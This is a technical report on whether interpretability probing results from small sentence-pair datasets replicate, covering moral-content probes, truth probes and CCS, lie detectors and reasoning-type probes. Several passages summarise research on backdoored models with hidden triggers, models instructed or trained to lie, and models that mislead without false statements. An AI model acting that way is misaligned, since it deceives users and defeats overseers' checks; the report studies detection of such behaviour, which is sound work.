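# Replicating interpretability findings that rest on small probing datasets

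## Probes, minimal pairs and what counts as replication

Probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network holds as it processes text. A researcher runs sentences through a language model, records the numbers the model computes on the way to its output, and trains a small separate classifier, the probe, to predict some property of each sentence from those numbers alone. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* traces the method to 2015, and for some years researchers used it mostly to study grammar. More recent probes target properties such as truth, deception and moral content. Many of these newer findings rest on a few dozen to a few hundred pairs of sentences that one team assembled, which leaves open whether they would hold on sentences that someone else wrote.

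### From a sentence to a score

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used 240 sentence pairs on moral content to study OLMo-2 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters and 16 layers. One pair is "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". The model splits each sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through its layers in turn. Each layer produces a vector (a list of numbers) for every token, called the token's activation or hidden state. At each layer, Reblitz-Richardson averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a sentence, then trained a separate linear probe on these averages.

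With the label 1 for the morally loaded sentence and 0 for the neutral one, a linear probe is this formula:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w^\top h_\ell + b)$$

The activation at layer $\ell$, $h_\ell$, is a vector of $d$ numbers. The vector $w$ holds one weight for each number, and $w^\top h_\ell$ is the sum of each number times its weight. The number $b$ shifts the threshold. The function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1, and $\hat{y}$ is the probe's estimate of the probability that the label is 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to reduce the error on the training sentences and does not change the language model. The vector $w$ is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe sorts sentences by how far along it their activations lie. A survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, gives the general form, with a matrix in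 place of $w$, for properties that take more than two values.

The researcher then tests the probe on sentences left out of its training. The held-out score is the fraction it classifies correctly. After the language model had trained for 36,000 steps, the probes on the 240 pairs averaged 0.96 across the layers, compared with about 0.5 for guessing.

Belinkov offers a notation that shows how much goes into such a number. Call the language model $f$ and the data that trained it $D_O$. The activation of text $x$ at layer $\ell$ is $f_\ell(x)$. The probe $g$ maps $f_\ell(x)$ to a property $z$, and the probing dataset $D_P = \{x^{(i)}, z^{(i)}\}$ supplies the labelled texts for training and testing it. The reported score is then

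$$\text{PERF}(g, f, D_O, D_P)$$

which has four arguments. A headline such as "the model encodes moral content" mentions the model and the property and drops the probing dataset. Belinkov remarked in 2021 that nobody had studied the effect of $D_P$, its size and composition, at all well.

### What a pair holds fixed

If a researcher took the betrayals from novels and the greetings from a phrasebook, a probe could score well by separating literary prose from phrasebook prose. The source of the text would then be an artefact, meaning a feature of the dataset that predicts the label but isn't part of the property under study. The usual remedy is the minimal pair, two texts with opposite labels that differ as little as possible, often by one word. Topic, length and syntax stay the same or nearly so.

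The formula shows why this helps. Write $x^+$ and $x^-$ for the two halves of a pair. The difference between their scores, before $\sigma$, is

$$w^\top f_\ell(x^+) - w^\top f_\ell(x^-) = w^\top\big(f_\ell(x^+) - f_\ell(x^-)\big)$$

so whatever adds equally to both activations cancels. Only the consequences of the swap remain.

The swapped word in a minimal pair is itself a cue to the label. If "betrayed" appears only in sentences with label 1, it predicts the label however carefully the rest of the sentence was written. Reblitz-Richardson describes a one-word swap as a lexical cue "by construction". A text-only baseline, which uses the dataset's words but none of the model's activations, measures how strong this cue is. On the 240 pairs, a classifier that used only which words occur in a sentence reached 0.86.

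The remaining ten-point gap between the word counts and the probe could also come from vocabulary. A word counter treats "betrayed" and "deceived" as unrelated, but language models tend to give words with similar uses similar vectors. A probe trained on sentences with "betrayed" can therefore often classify a sentence with "deceived" correctly without using the other words, even if "deceived" never appeared in training. Reblitz-Richardson similarly reads the early rise in this probe's accuracy as the point where morally loaded vocabulary becomes separable from neutral vocabulary. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) raises the same problem for grammar, where a probe for grammatical category may succeed because of the identity of the individual words.

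A related problem arises when two real properties are confounded, meaning that they vary together in the data. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, give a toy case about translation into Spanish, which marks gender. In their imaginary data, every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. A single neuron (one of the numbers in an activation) determines whether the model produces a masculine word. The neuron could be responding to doctors or to men. Both descriptions fit every example, though the first would be evidence of bias and the second would be harmless. Telling them apart requires examples of female doctors or of men who are not doctors.

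### Readable, represented, used

A high held-out score supports a fairly narrow claim. The label is readable from these activations, by a probe of this kind, on texts like these. In the language of information theory, the activation $h$ carries mutual information about the property $z$:

$$I(z; h) = H(z) - H(z \mid h)$$

where $H(z)$ is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the activation and $H(z \mid h)$ is what remains afterwards. With balanced labels $H(z)$ is one bit, and a probe that is right 96 per cent of the time implies that the activation supplies at least 0.76 of it (leaving sampling error aside). That is a lot of information. It is, however, information relative to a particular population of texts, and the probing dataset defines the population. In the toy data about doctors, "doctor" and "male" are the same variable, so the neuron carries exactly as much information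 about one as about the other, and a million more examples of the same kind would not change this.

Researchers often want to make the stronger claim that the model represents the property in general. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, sets out four conditions that together suffice for an internal state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables behaviour related to the feature that is robust to small changes of circumstance, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. A probe score is evidence about only the first condition. Yetman's example is a street map of Toronto, which carries information about both the city's streets and the ink available at the factory that printed it. A walker uses only the information about the streets, so the map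 represents only the streets, even though an expert with a microscope could identify the ink with high accuracy.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) adds a requirement of uniformity, meaning that a representation of belief should work the same way across domains. Uniformity comes in degrees, and a score from a single dataset gives almost no evidence of it. A direction that separates true from false statements about cities might not do so for statements about chemistry, and the only way to find out is to test it on them.

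The other ambitious claim is that the model uses the property, meaning that the information affects its output. Yetman counts use as part of representation, but the two are worth distinguishing because either can fail without the other. A direction could track truth in every domain without affecting the output, or drive the output while tracking only a handful of words.

To test use, a researcher has to intervene. In amnesic probing, the researcher deletes from each activation its component along the probe's direction,

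$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

lets the model carry on from $\tilde{h}$, and checks whether its behaviour changes. Belinkov reports that when Elazar and colleagues did this for grammatical properties in 2021, a high probing score did not always go with a large drop in the model's performance. The test is lopsided, as Barez and colleagues point out. A drop is evidence of use, provided the deletion took out nothing else, but an unchanged output proves little, since the model may hold the same information in a second place.

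Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested which parts of a probe affect a model's behaviour. They used an existing truth probe and had Gemma-2-9B-Instruct judge factual statements true or false under an instruction to answer deceptively. With a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into thousands of simpler components called features, they ranked the features once by their weight in the probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13 and 27 per cent of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing random ones flipped 1 per cent. When they repeated the analysis on five resamples of the data, the first two figures were closer, at roughly 10 and 6 per cent, so 27 per cent is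 best treated as the top of the range. The order of the three groups stayed the same every time. Even when a probe's direction affects behaviour, then, much of what makes the probe accurate can have little effect on the model's answers.

### Running it again

Intervention tests whether a model uses a property, but some kind of repetition is needed to tell whether a finding is about that property at all or only about one set of sentences. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) found that different sciences use "reproducible" and "replicable" in contradictory ways. It uses "reproducible" for results obtained again with the same data and code, and "replicable" for results obtained again with newly collected data. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, call an interpretation reproducible when it holds on inputs unlike the training data.

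This report follows the National Academies' usage, but with a stricter requirement for replication. Reproduction means rerunning the same analysis on the same data. Replication means testing the same claim on an independent dataset, one that shares no items, templates, sources or generating procedure with the original. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) counts work as replicable if it holds on different data, presumably drawn from a similar distribution or by a similar method. That standard is too loose for probing, because sentences written by a similar method tend to share the same artefact.

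Between reproduction and replication lie several intermediate checks, and each removes a different doubt.

| What the researcher changes | The doubt it removes |
|---|---|
| Nothing (reproduction) | The reported number does not follow from the stated data and code |
| The random seed of the probe's training | The score depends on a lucky starting point |
| The split into training and test items | The score depends on which pairs landed in the test set |
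| The language model | The result is a quirk of one trained network |
| The whole dataset (replication) | The result comes from some feature of the original dataset |

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI system to re-run 30 interpretability research projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people, and found at least one reproducibility failure in over 90 per cent of them. Their rule was strict, since a project failed if any one of three runs found a fault, and most of the faults were things like missing packages and mismatched array shapes. The choice of data split can also change the result. On a companion set of 200 pairs, Reblitz-Richardson tried four random splits and recorded how many steps the language model had trained for when average probe accuracy reached 0.70. It took 4,000 steps with two of the splits and 7,000 with the other two.

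Still, a finding can pass every check in the table except replication and reflect only the artefact. Let $a(x)$ be the artefact, for example whether the text contains a morally loaded word, and suppose that $a(x) = z$ for every item in $D_P$. A probe that tracks $a$ and a probe that tracks $z$ then give the same answer on every item, so they score the same on any split. Retraining with a different seed doesn't show which of the two the probe tracks. Switching to a new language model doesn't help either if its activations also carry $a$, and all language models carry plenty of information about the words they have just processed. The researcher needs a text where $a(x)$ and $z$ differ, and $D_P$ contains none.

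Real artefacts are seldom this perfect. Word counts scored 0.86 on the moral pairs rather than 1.0, so the dataset contains exceptions that a researcher could examine, though a small set will not have many. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (2019) makes the same distinction in different terms. It classes new seeds and new splits as tests of "statistical" replicability, and warns that a result without "conceptual" replicability may depend on unobserved aspects of how the data came about. The six standards that Barez and colleagues recommend for probing studies include stability across seeds and data splits, but none requires a second dataset.

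An independent dataset can expose an artefact in the original dataset, but it may also contain the same artefact. For example, two teams working separately might both write their immoral sentences with the same forty verbs. A successful replication is therefore stronger evidence when the two datasets were constructed more differently.

A researcher can either train a new probe on the new data or apply the old probe unchanged, with the same $w$ and $b$. Training a new probe shows whether the property is readable in that data as well, but the new probe may rely on a different artefact. Applying the old probe is a transfer test, which is harder to pass by accident because whatever the probe relied on in the first dataset has to predict the label in the second.

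Barez and colleagues describe a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues took the detector's direction from generic pairs, such as a "yes" and a "no" to the question whether the model was doing something dangerous, with no example of the trigger or the behaviour. On the triggered model, the detector reached an AUROC above 0.99, meaning that it almost always scored a random triggered input above a random ordinary one. MacDiarmid and colleagues explained that the two groups of activations lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them.

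## Case 1: directions for true and false statements

The longest series of re-tests in the field concerns probes for truth. A probe that could identify true statements from a model's activations would work as a lie detector, so other teams have checked each promising result. The studies from 2022 to 2024 used models that are now several generations old, but they produced most of the tests and explanations that later work builds on.

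### The trouble with "not"

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For the first five topics, they filled in sentences with values from tables. They made false statements by taking a value from another row, so "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" became "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They used ChatGPT to generate the scientific facts and their opposites, which two people then checked. They ran the statements through OPT-6.7b and LLaMA2-7b and trained a small neural network on the activations to predict whether each statement was true.

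They trained this classifier on five topics at a time and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't rely on the vocabulary of any one topic. Its average accuracy at the best layer was 71 per cent for OPT and 83 per cent for LLaMA2. For LLaMA2, accuracy ranged from 69 per cent on elements to 92 per cent on cities. The same kind of classifier reached only 54 per cent with sentence vectors from BERT, an older and smaller language model. On 245 sentences generated by OPT, the OPT classifier reached only 56 to 64 per cent, depending on the layer.

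Nearly all the training statements were affirmative, though. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the classifier for a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and tested it on negated versions of the statements about science and companies. After training on the other topics, it scored 0.81 to 0.83 on the scientific facts and 0.37 to 0.41 on their negations. It scored 0.72 to 0.77 on the company statements and 0.43 to 0.56 on their negations. Five of the six scores on negated statements were below chance.

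A classifier that had learned nothing relevant to negated statements would score about 0.5 on them. A lower score requires systematic errors, which would occur if the classifier tracked whether the things in a sentence belong together. Earth, orbit and sun do, so it would label both "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" true, and be wrong about the second. It would also be wrong about "Ice doesn't sink in water", which it would label false because ice and sinking don't belong together. A classifier that ignored "not" altogether and scored 0.82 on affirmative statements would score about 0.18 on their negations. The observed 0.37 is between that and chance, so "not" presumably had some effect on the output, but too little.

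Azaria and Mitchell had printed the classifier's output for two negated sentences, "Humans don't need water" and "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress". It correctly rated both as false, but so would a classifier that rated every negated sentence as false. The examples included no true negated sentences, which are needed to tell these classifiers apart.

The negated test sets reuse the original items, so this wasn't a replication on independent data, but because only the negation changed, the cause of the failure is fairly easy to see. Levinstein and Herrmann also tried to fix the failure by adding 550 negated company statements and the affirmative science statements to the training data. The score on negated science rose only to between 0.53 and 0.60. This second test is harsher than it looks, because every test sentence now had a nearly identical sentence with the opposite label in the training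 data, which can lower a score by itself.

They doubted that more data would solve the problem. Training with labels requires statements that people can label beyond dispute, and among such statements truth coincides with many other properties, such as being commonly believed, easy to verify online, or likely to appear in a textbook. A researcher can separate truth from some of these properties, as the negated sets did for one of them. Separating it from all of them would require contested statements, for which nobody has reliable labels.

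### Searching without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had already tried to find a truth direction without labels. They were concerned that a model may output falsehoods because its training rewarded it for imitating human errors or for producing answers that look right to human raters. If the model's activations still carried the correct answer, a probe might recover it even where no person could supply a label. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation opposite truth values, since the two can't both be true or both be false.

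CCS starts from a yes-no question and turns it into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Call them $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$. The most obvious difference between their activations comes from the last word, so CCS subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation. It then trains a linear probe $p$ to minimise

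$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2\Big)$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 for every statement. The second term discourages this by adding 0.25 to the loss for outputs of 0.5 and 0.5, but only 0.01 for outputs of 0.9 and 0.1. The formula uses no labels. To answer a question, CCS averages $p(x_i^+)$ and $1 - p(x_i^-)$ and treats anything above 0.5 as "yes".

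A CCS probe that gets every question wrong has much the same loss as one that gets every question right, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's output means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the test labels and kept the better one, which means a CCS probe can't score below 50 per cent.

CCS averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy across five models and ten datasets, which included film reviews, news topics and reading comprehension. The models' own answers averaged 67.2 per cent after a correction for their bias towards one answer, and a linear probe trained with labels reached 83.7. Burns and colleagues also put a series of wrongly answered questions in front of the prompt. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1 to 83.8. This is consistent with CCS finding something more stable than the model's output,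 but the evidence comes from one model, since the misleading prefix had little effect on most of the others.

Levinstein and Herrmann also re-tested CCS on LLaMA 30b, using plain sentences and their negations as the pairs. The loss fell nearly to zero, but accuracy stayed between 50 and 57 per cent. At one layer, the probe's average output was 0.990 for affirmative sentences and 0.012 for negated ones. It had separated the sentences by whether they contained a negation, which satisfies both terms of the loss almost perfectly. Subtracting the averages was supposed to prevent this. These figures come from a probe with a hidden layer, which can use differences that remain after the subtraction, but Levinstein and Herrmann report similar outcomes for the other variants they tried.

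### A perfect loss for any labelling

Negation was one instance of a more general problem. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every possible way of sorting the questions into two groups has a probe with zero loss. The proof takes two lines. Let $h(q_i)$ be any function that gives each question a 0 or a 1, whether by its true answer, by a coin toss or by the number of letters in it. Define a probe by $p(x_i^+) = h(q_i)$ and $p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i)$ and insert it into the loss:

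$$\big[h(q_i) - (1 - (1 - h(q_i)))\big]^2 = 0, \qquad \min\{h(q_i),\, 1 - h(q_i)\}^2 = 0$$

The second expression is zero because one of the two numbers is always zero. The probe's answer to each question is then $h(q_i)$ itself. There are $2^n$ such labellings of $n$ questions. For the 600 training questions that Burns and colleagues took from a typical dataset, that number has 181 digits, and the true labelling has the same loss as all the others.

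A second theorem covers imperfect probes. For any probe and any selection of questions, replacing $p$ with $1 - p$ on both halves of the selected pairs doesn't change the value of a slightly corrected, symmetric version of the loss. Any starting probe can therefore be turned into any classifier without changing this loss.

The theorems don't show that a linear probe can express all these labellings, or that training would find them. Which one CCS finds depends on what is prominent in the activations, and this has to be tested empirically. Farquhar and colleagues did so with film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. With ordinary prompts, CCS recovered whether a review was positive. They then appended "Banana" to the prompts for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy at distinguishing positive from negative reviews dropped to chance, and many of the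 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, sorted the data perfectly by the appended word. So did two standard methods that have no consistency condition, principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, and k-means clustering.

A probe that simply detected "Banana" would not minimise the CCS loss. Both halves of a pair end in the same word, so the probe would give both a high value and violate the first term of the loss. The zero-loss probe from the theorem instead gives a high value to "positive" when the prompt ends in "Banana" and to "negative" when it ends in "Shed", so it tracks a combination of the label and the final word. A linear probe can do this only if the activations carry that combination along some direction, and few people who check a dataset for artefacts would think to look for such a combination.

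In a more realistic version of the experiment, the prompt said that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the results fit equally well if the probes tracked whether the two uses of "positive" or "negative" in the text matched. In a third version, Alice gave no opinion on the item in question, but the examples in the prompt showed that she answered wrongly about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then predicted her wrong answer about companies, while PCA and k-means mostly did not.

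Supervised linear probes worked well in all of these experiments, so the activations still carried the right answer, and labels were enough to find it. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference within a pair, and CCS then finds the next most prominent one, which may not be knowledge.

### What the search added

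A few months before those proofs, *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) compared CCS with untrained probes. On some easy datasets, probes with random weights averaged 75 per cent accuracy. This is partly because a probe's output can be read in two ways, and keeping whichever reading scores better puts most random directions above 50 per cent. CCS and supervised probes both did better than random ones, but the sensible baseline for comparison is well above 50 per cent.

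Roger also ran CCS repeatedly, each time forcing the new probe to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. Accuracy had hardly dropped after twenty rounds. For UnifiedQA, excluding the first direction lowered it from 92 to 91 per cent. If twenty unrelated directions all predict truth this well, it is hard to argue that CCS has found the one that matters. But a single probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well as a separate probe for each, which suggests that CCS finds something the datasets share.

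One of the inventors of CCS replied in the comments that raising accuracy from 75 to 95 per cent means a fifth as many errors, so the training clearly had an effect. The inventor added that Burns and colleagues had never claimed to find a unique direction. The twenty probes might well be equivalent in practice, since many directions can separate clusters that lie far apart, as with MacDiarmid and colleagues' detector.

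The last point is a good one. Suppose that true statements sit at $(1, 1, \ldots, 1)$ and false ones at $(-1, -1, \ldots, -1)$. Each coordinate is then a perfect classifier, and the coordinates are at right angles to each other, yet there is only one distinction in the data. Roger's results are consistent with this example. When he removed the direction from the average false statement to the average true one, CCS and supervised probes both fell to chance. Finding out whether the twenty probes track one property or several would take a different experiment, which tests whether they disagree about new texts.

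The reply doesn't help with the banana problem. If CCS is a clustering method, as its inventor described it there, somebody still has to establish what the clusters represent. Farquhar and colleagues cite a calculation by Emmons from the original results, in which PCA on the same paired activations was 97 to 98 per cent as effective as CCS. Most of CCS's effectiveness therefore seems to come from the paired prompts rather than the logic in the loss function.

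### Two directions instead of one

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, returned to labelled data and tried to explain the failure on negated statements. They built a family of datasets, each with one template: cities and their countries, Spanish words and their translations, "x is larger than y", "x is smaller than y". They negated some of these statements with "not" and joined others with "and" or "or". Because statements within a dataset vary little except in truth, while the datasets differ from each other in large and known ways, researchers can test whether true and false statements separate along the same direction in each dataset.

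The direction separating true from false statements sometimes differed between datasets. In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction for statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations in the early layers, at right angles to it further on, and aligned with it in later layers. The directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were opposite in the 13-billion-parameter model and aligned in the 70-billion-parameter one. Marks and Tegmark suggested that two features were involved. One is truth, and the other might be something like close association, which Beijing has with China whether or not the sentence contains a "not". The second feature correlates positively with truth in affirmative statements and negatively in negated ones, so training a probe on both kinds should cancel it.

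They also considered whether the probes might be tracking how probable the text was. In the largest model, the correlation between truth and probability is 0.85 for the city statements. It is −0.63 for the negated statements, because the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false. A direction that works on both datasets can't simply be tracking probability.

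Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned the idea of two features into an equation. They approximated the activation of a statement as

$$\hat{a} = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation for the dataset, $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector $t_G$ is a general truth direction. The vector $t_P$ is a polarity-sensitive one, which points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

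The equation shows when a probe will fail. In affirmative statements, truth moves the activation along $t_G + t_P$, so a probe that takes the difference between the average true and average false statement learns that direction. In negated statements, truth moves the activation along $t_G - t_P$. Apply the first probe to a negated statement, and its score relative to the average is

$$\tau\,(t_G + t_P)^\top (t_G - t_P) = \tau\,\big(\lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2\big)$$

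Whether the probe transfers between affirmative and negated statements depends on which vector is longer. If $t_P$ is longer, the sign flips and the probe scores below chance, as Levinstein and Herrmann's did on negated facts (their probe wasn't linear, but the reasoning is similar). If the two are equally long, the directions for affirmative and negated statements are at right angles and the probe scores at chance. If $t_G$ is longer, the probe transfers. Marks and Tegmark saw all three outcomes in successive layers of one model. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels $t_P$ and leaves $t_G$.

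Bürger and colleagues fitted both vectors on LLaMA3-8B with six topics, leaving out one topic at a time for testing. $t_G$ separated true from false statements with an AUROC of about 0.98, whether the statements were affirmative or negated. The AUROC for $t_P$ was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones, so negation reversed the order in which $t_P$ ranked true and false statements. Adding German translations and statements containing "and" or "or" didn't reveal a substantial third direction, and five other models showed a similar pair of directions.

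They also removed both directions from the activations and trained a new probe. True and false statements about cities were still linearly separable, but the new direction did not separate them on other topics. This direction is an artefact of the cities dataset, and a probe trained only on cities can rely on it.

For practical lie detection, they built a classifier, TTPD, that reduces each activation to two numbers: its position along $t_G$ and its position along a direction that separates affirmative from negated statements. They trained it on plain factual statements, then applied it unchanged to role-play scenarios written by Pacchiardi and colleagues. In one scenario, an estate agent who needs a sale tells a buyer that a house with termites has no bug problem. In a companion version, the claim is true. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and its second column shows results for probes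 trained only on sentences like "The city of Bhopal is in India".

| Method | Topics left out of training | Role-play lies |
|---|---|---|
| TTPD | 93.9 | 93.8 |
| Mass-mean probe (difference of averages) | 92.2 | 90.5 |
| Logistic regression (the usual linear probe) | 94.6 | 79 |
| CCS | 84.8 | 73 |

Logistic regression narrowly scored highest on new topics but lost more than fifteen points on the scenarios. Leaving out a topic is evidently a much weaker test than testing on someone else's dataset.

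TTPD's score of 94 per cent covers only the 104 of 208 responses that Bürger judged unambiguous when sorting them by hand. Half of the prompts also contain an incentive to lie, and the lies come from that half, so a probe that responded to the incentive rather than the lie would score well too. TTPD's training data contained no incentives, so it would respond to them only by coincidence, which is less likely but possible.

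### Personas and other people's data

By now the claim was specifically that, in simple factual statements, the same direction separates true from false across topics, negation and some changes of grammar. For such statements, it has held up reasonably well on data from several sources, including two more varied collections that Bürger and colleagues took from earlier work. The word "universal" in their title meant across different language models, and they noted that other kinds of statement might reveal further structure.

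More recent tests have moved further from the original templates. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) cites two re-tests from 2025 whose titles state their conclusions: *The geometries of truth are orthogonal across tasks* and *LLM knowledge is brittle: Truthfulness representations rely on superficial resemblance*. The important test is whether a probe from one task still works on another. Finding that probes are at right angles isn't decisive alone, since Roger's twenty probes were too, and they agreed with the labels almost equally often.

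*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers a plausible explanation of why a truth direction would exist. Its single-layer toy model was trained on text in which true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false alongside false. Distinguishing the two kinds of text helps such a model predict what comes next. The toy model first memorised individual facts and, much later in training, learned to separate true from false along a line. The paper also reports supporting evidence from full-sized models. If those models learn the distinction for the same reason, the direction may reflect which other statements a claim appears with as much as whether the claim is true, and these differ when a text is consistently wrong.

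CCS has also returned in a modified form. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, applied it to pairs of harmful and safe statements, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". They added "Yes" and "No" to each statement, which gives four texts per pair, and computed a contradiction index:

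$$CI = p(x^+)\,p(\bar{x}^+) + p(x^-)\,p(\bar{x}^-)$$

Here $x$ is the safe statement and $\bar{x}$ is the harmful one. The index is high when the probe treats the two alike, for instance when it gives "Yes" a high value after both.

The data from Sadiekh and colleagues correct the flaw that undermined the earlier probes. In a set of 1,250 statements built by negation, "not" occurs in 53 per cent of the harmful statements and 48 per cent of the safe ones, so the word alone barely predicts the label. In a control set, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". For the larger of their 16 models, this changed the index by 0.32 on average, compared with 0.07 between two ways of writing the pairs. The probes evidently responded to how "not" changes a sentence's meaning, at least in the cases kept for this comparison, where accuracy had reached 0.625.

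CCS reached an accuracy of 0.75, which is a low threshold, in 28 per cent of layers in the larger models (up to nine billion parameters) and in under 2 per cent of layers in the smaller ones. Harmful and safe are also different properties from false and true, so the study is more informative about how to control for negation than about whether CCS finds truth.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, including Bürger, 2026) is the most direct challenge to truth probes. The team had three models play characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 responses, which people then reviewed. Such a character believes the false answer, so a probe can track either what is true or what the character believes. Many of the eight probes tested, all from earlier studies, failed to flag the falsehoods reliably, especially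 when correct and incorrect answers came from the same persona prompt.

When the prompt is the same on both sides, recognising the role does not improve a probe's score. The estate-agent scenarios lacked that control, so differences between the prompts could have helped the probe. The finding also resembles the earlier Alice result, but that result concerned probes trained without labels, and the missing labels could explain it. Von Klinski and colleagues propose, among other remedies, training data in which truth no longer varies together with other concepts. This would separate truth from personas, as the negated datasets separated it from the word "not".

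Larger models may help with part of this. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four detectors, two of them probes, on 31 open-weight models of up to a trillion parameters. All four improved with the model's capability when a prompt induced the lie, but the probes did much worse on models that had learned to lie in training. A truth probe may also be the wrong tool for some forms of deception, since *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some models reliably mislead without stating anything false.

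## Case 2: deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning

Researchers revealed flaws in early truth probes by testing them on negated statements. They could write these examples, which the original datasets lacked, because "not" can appear in both true and false sentences. Studies of reasoning types mostly lack comparable examples. Researchers usually take each type of question from a different benchmark, so a question's type and source are perfectly correlated.

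Logicians commonly divide reasoning into three types, following Charles Sanders Peirce. Suppose that everything in a certain bag is white. Deduction applies this rule to a case, so if some balls were in the bag, they must be white. Abduction looks for an explanation, so if some balls are white, they may have been in the bag. Induction arrives at the rule from cases, as when someone draws several white balls from the bag and concludes that everything in it is probably white. Only deduction guarantees its conclusion. If language models used different internal mechanisms for the three types, training on one might do little to improve the others.

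Wang and Lei (2026), in *Knowledge Vector of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, report that models represent deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning largely separately. They used one dataset for each type, trained a probe on each to tell successful attempts from failed ones, and treated the probe's weights as the direction for that type. The three directions were nearly at right angles, but so are random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions. The datasets also differ in more than the type of reasoning. For example, Wang and Lei scored the inductive answers, which were free text, by overlap with a reference answer, and scored the other two types as right or wrong.

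### A perfect score from three benchmarks

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, built a dataset in the usual way, taking 250 questions from each of three benchmarks and labelling each one by its benchmark. They then examined what a probe could have learned from the dataset. The last column gives the percentage that the model, Qwen3-14B, answered correctly.

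| Type | Benchmark | Form of the question | Options | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive | LogiQA 2.0 | A passage and a question about what follows from it | 4 | 73.2 |
| Inductive | ARC-Challenge | A science question | 4 | 93.6 |
| Abductive | αNLI | Two observations and possible explanations | 2 | 91.2 |

They recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt and trained a linear probe at every layer to predict the reasoning type. Held-out accuracy rose from near chance in the early layers to 100 per cent at layer 32 of 40. None of 5,000 random shuffles of the labels did as well.

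The three groups of activations also differed in intrinsic dimensionality, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which a group varies. It was 20.6 for deductive questions, 28.5 for inductive ones and 33.6 for abductive ones. Researchers often cite results like these as evidence that a model represents each type of reasoning separately. Sahoo and colleagues set out to show that the format of the questions could explain these results.

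### From 100 per cent to chance

They first trained a probe to predict the benchmark instead of the reasoning type. It also scored 100 per cent. This was inevitable because type and benchmark coincide on every question, just as "doctor" and "male" do in Lee and colleagues' toy data.

A second classifier saw only the number of answer options and scored 33.3 per cent. Guessing would achieve the same score, yet Sahoo and colleagues read the result as confirmation that the number of options is an easy cue. The classifier should have scored about 66.7 per cent. Two options always mean an abductive question, and four options mean a deductive or inductive one with equal likelihood, so it could get 250 + 250 of the 750 questions right. Something probably went wrong in this check, though it has little bearing on the rest of the analysis.

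Sahoo and colleagues then left out αNLI and compared only the four-option questions from LogiQA and ARC-Challenge. The probe still separated the two almost perfectly, so the number of options can't be the whole explanation. They attribute the remaining separation to vocabulary, syntax and subject matter. Those differ between a logic passage and a science question, but the reasoning type they assigned differs too.

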